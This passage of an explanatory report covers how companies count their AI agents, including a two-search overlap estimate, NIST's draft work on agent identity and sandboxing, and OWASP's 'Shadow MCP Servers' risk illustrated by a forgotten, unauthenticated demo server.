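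The number of agents also depends heavily on how an agent is defined. Under Defender's rule, Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one computer for one user is a single agent. But if 500 employees each use two such products on two computers, Defender counts 2,000 agents, while a count of client IDs could give two. If a survey doesn't define "agent", its results will mix these different kinds of count.

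A company can get a rough estimate of its own by comparing two independent searches. Suppose network monitoring finds 60 agents, a search of staff computers finds 40, and 24 appear in both. The computer search has found 24 of the network's 60 agents, or 40%. If it finds the same share of all agents, then its 40 agents are 40% of the total:

total ≈ (60 × 40) / 24 = 100

The two searches together found 76 different agents, so about 24 would still be missing. This estimate only works if both searches count agents in the same way. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss an agent on a personal laptop. Even so, the company learns more about its own agents from this estimate than it would from an industry average.

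### NIST and OWASP

NIST hasn't issued final guidance on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published in February to find out what a project on the subject should cover. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session in November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. These came from people who chose to comment, so they don't show how common any practice is.

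The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). Its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists a summary of the responses and an online resource hub. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". The NCCoE will take further comments as it releases material, with no fixed deadline.

Fisher and Galluzzo's post gives the clearest idea of NIST's current thinking. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. They are particularly concerned about agents that run under an employee's local account, because these can impersonate the employee and make a central registry hard to maintain. They suggest running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach.

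OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers a related problem in the ninth entry of its MCP Top 10, "Shadow MCP Servers". These are MCP servers that operate outside a company's security governance. OWASP says developers and researchers often set them up for experiments or convenience, frequently with default passwords or loose settings. The list is still in beta, so the entry may change.

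Finding an unapproved server can also help a company find unregistered agents, since the server's logs may show which agents have been using it.

Microsoft's *MCP09*, a guide to the OWASP entry, illustrates the risk with a data science team that sets up a server for a conference demonstration. The server has no authentication, is open to the Internet and holds credentials for internal databases. The team forgets about it, and three months later an outside researcher finds it in a scan. An owner and an expiry date would have given someone a reason to shut the server down after the conference. The company could also have found it by scanning its own Internet addresses.
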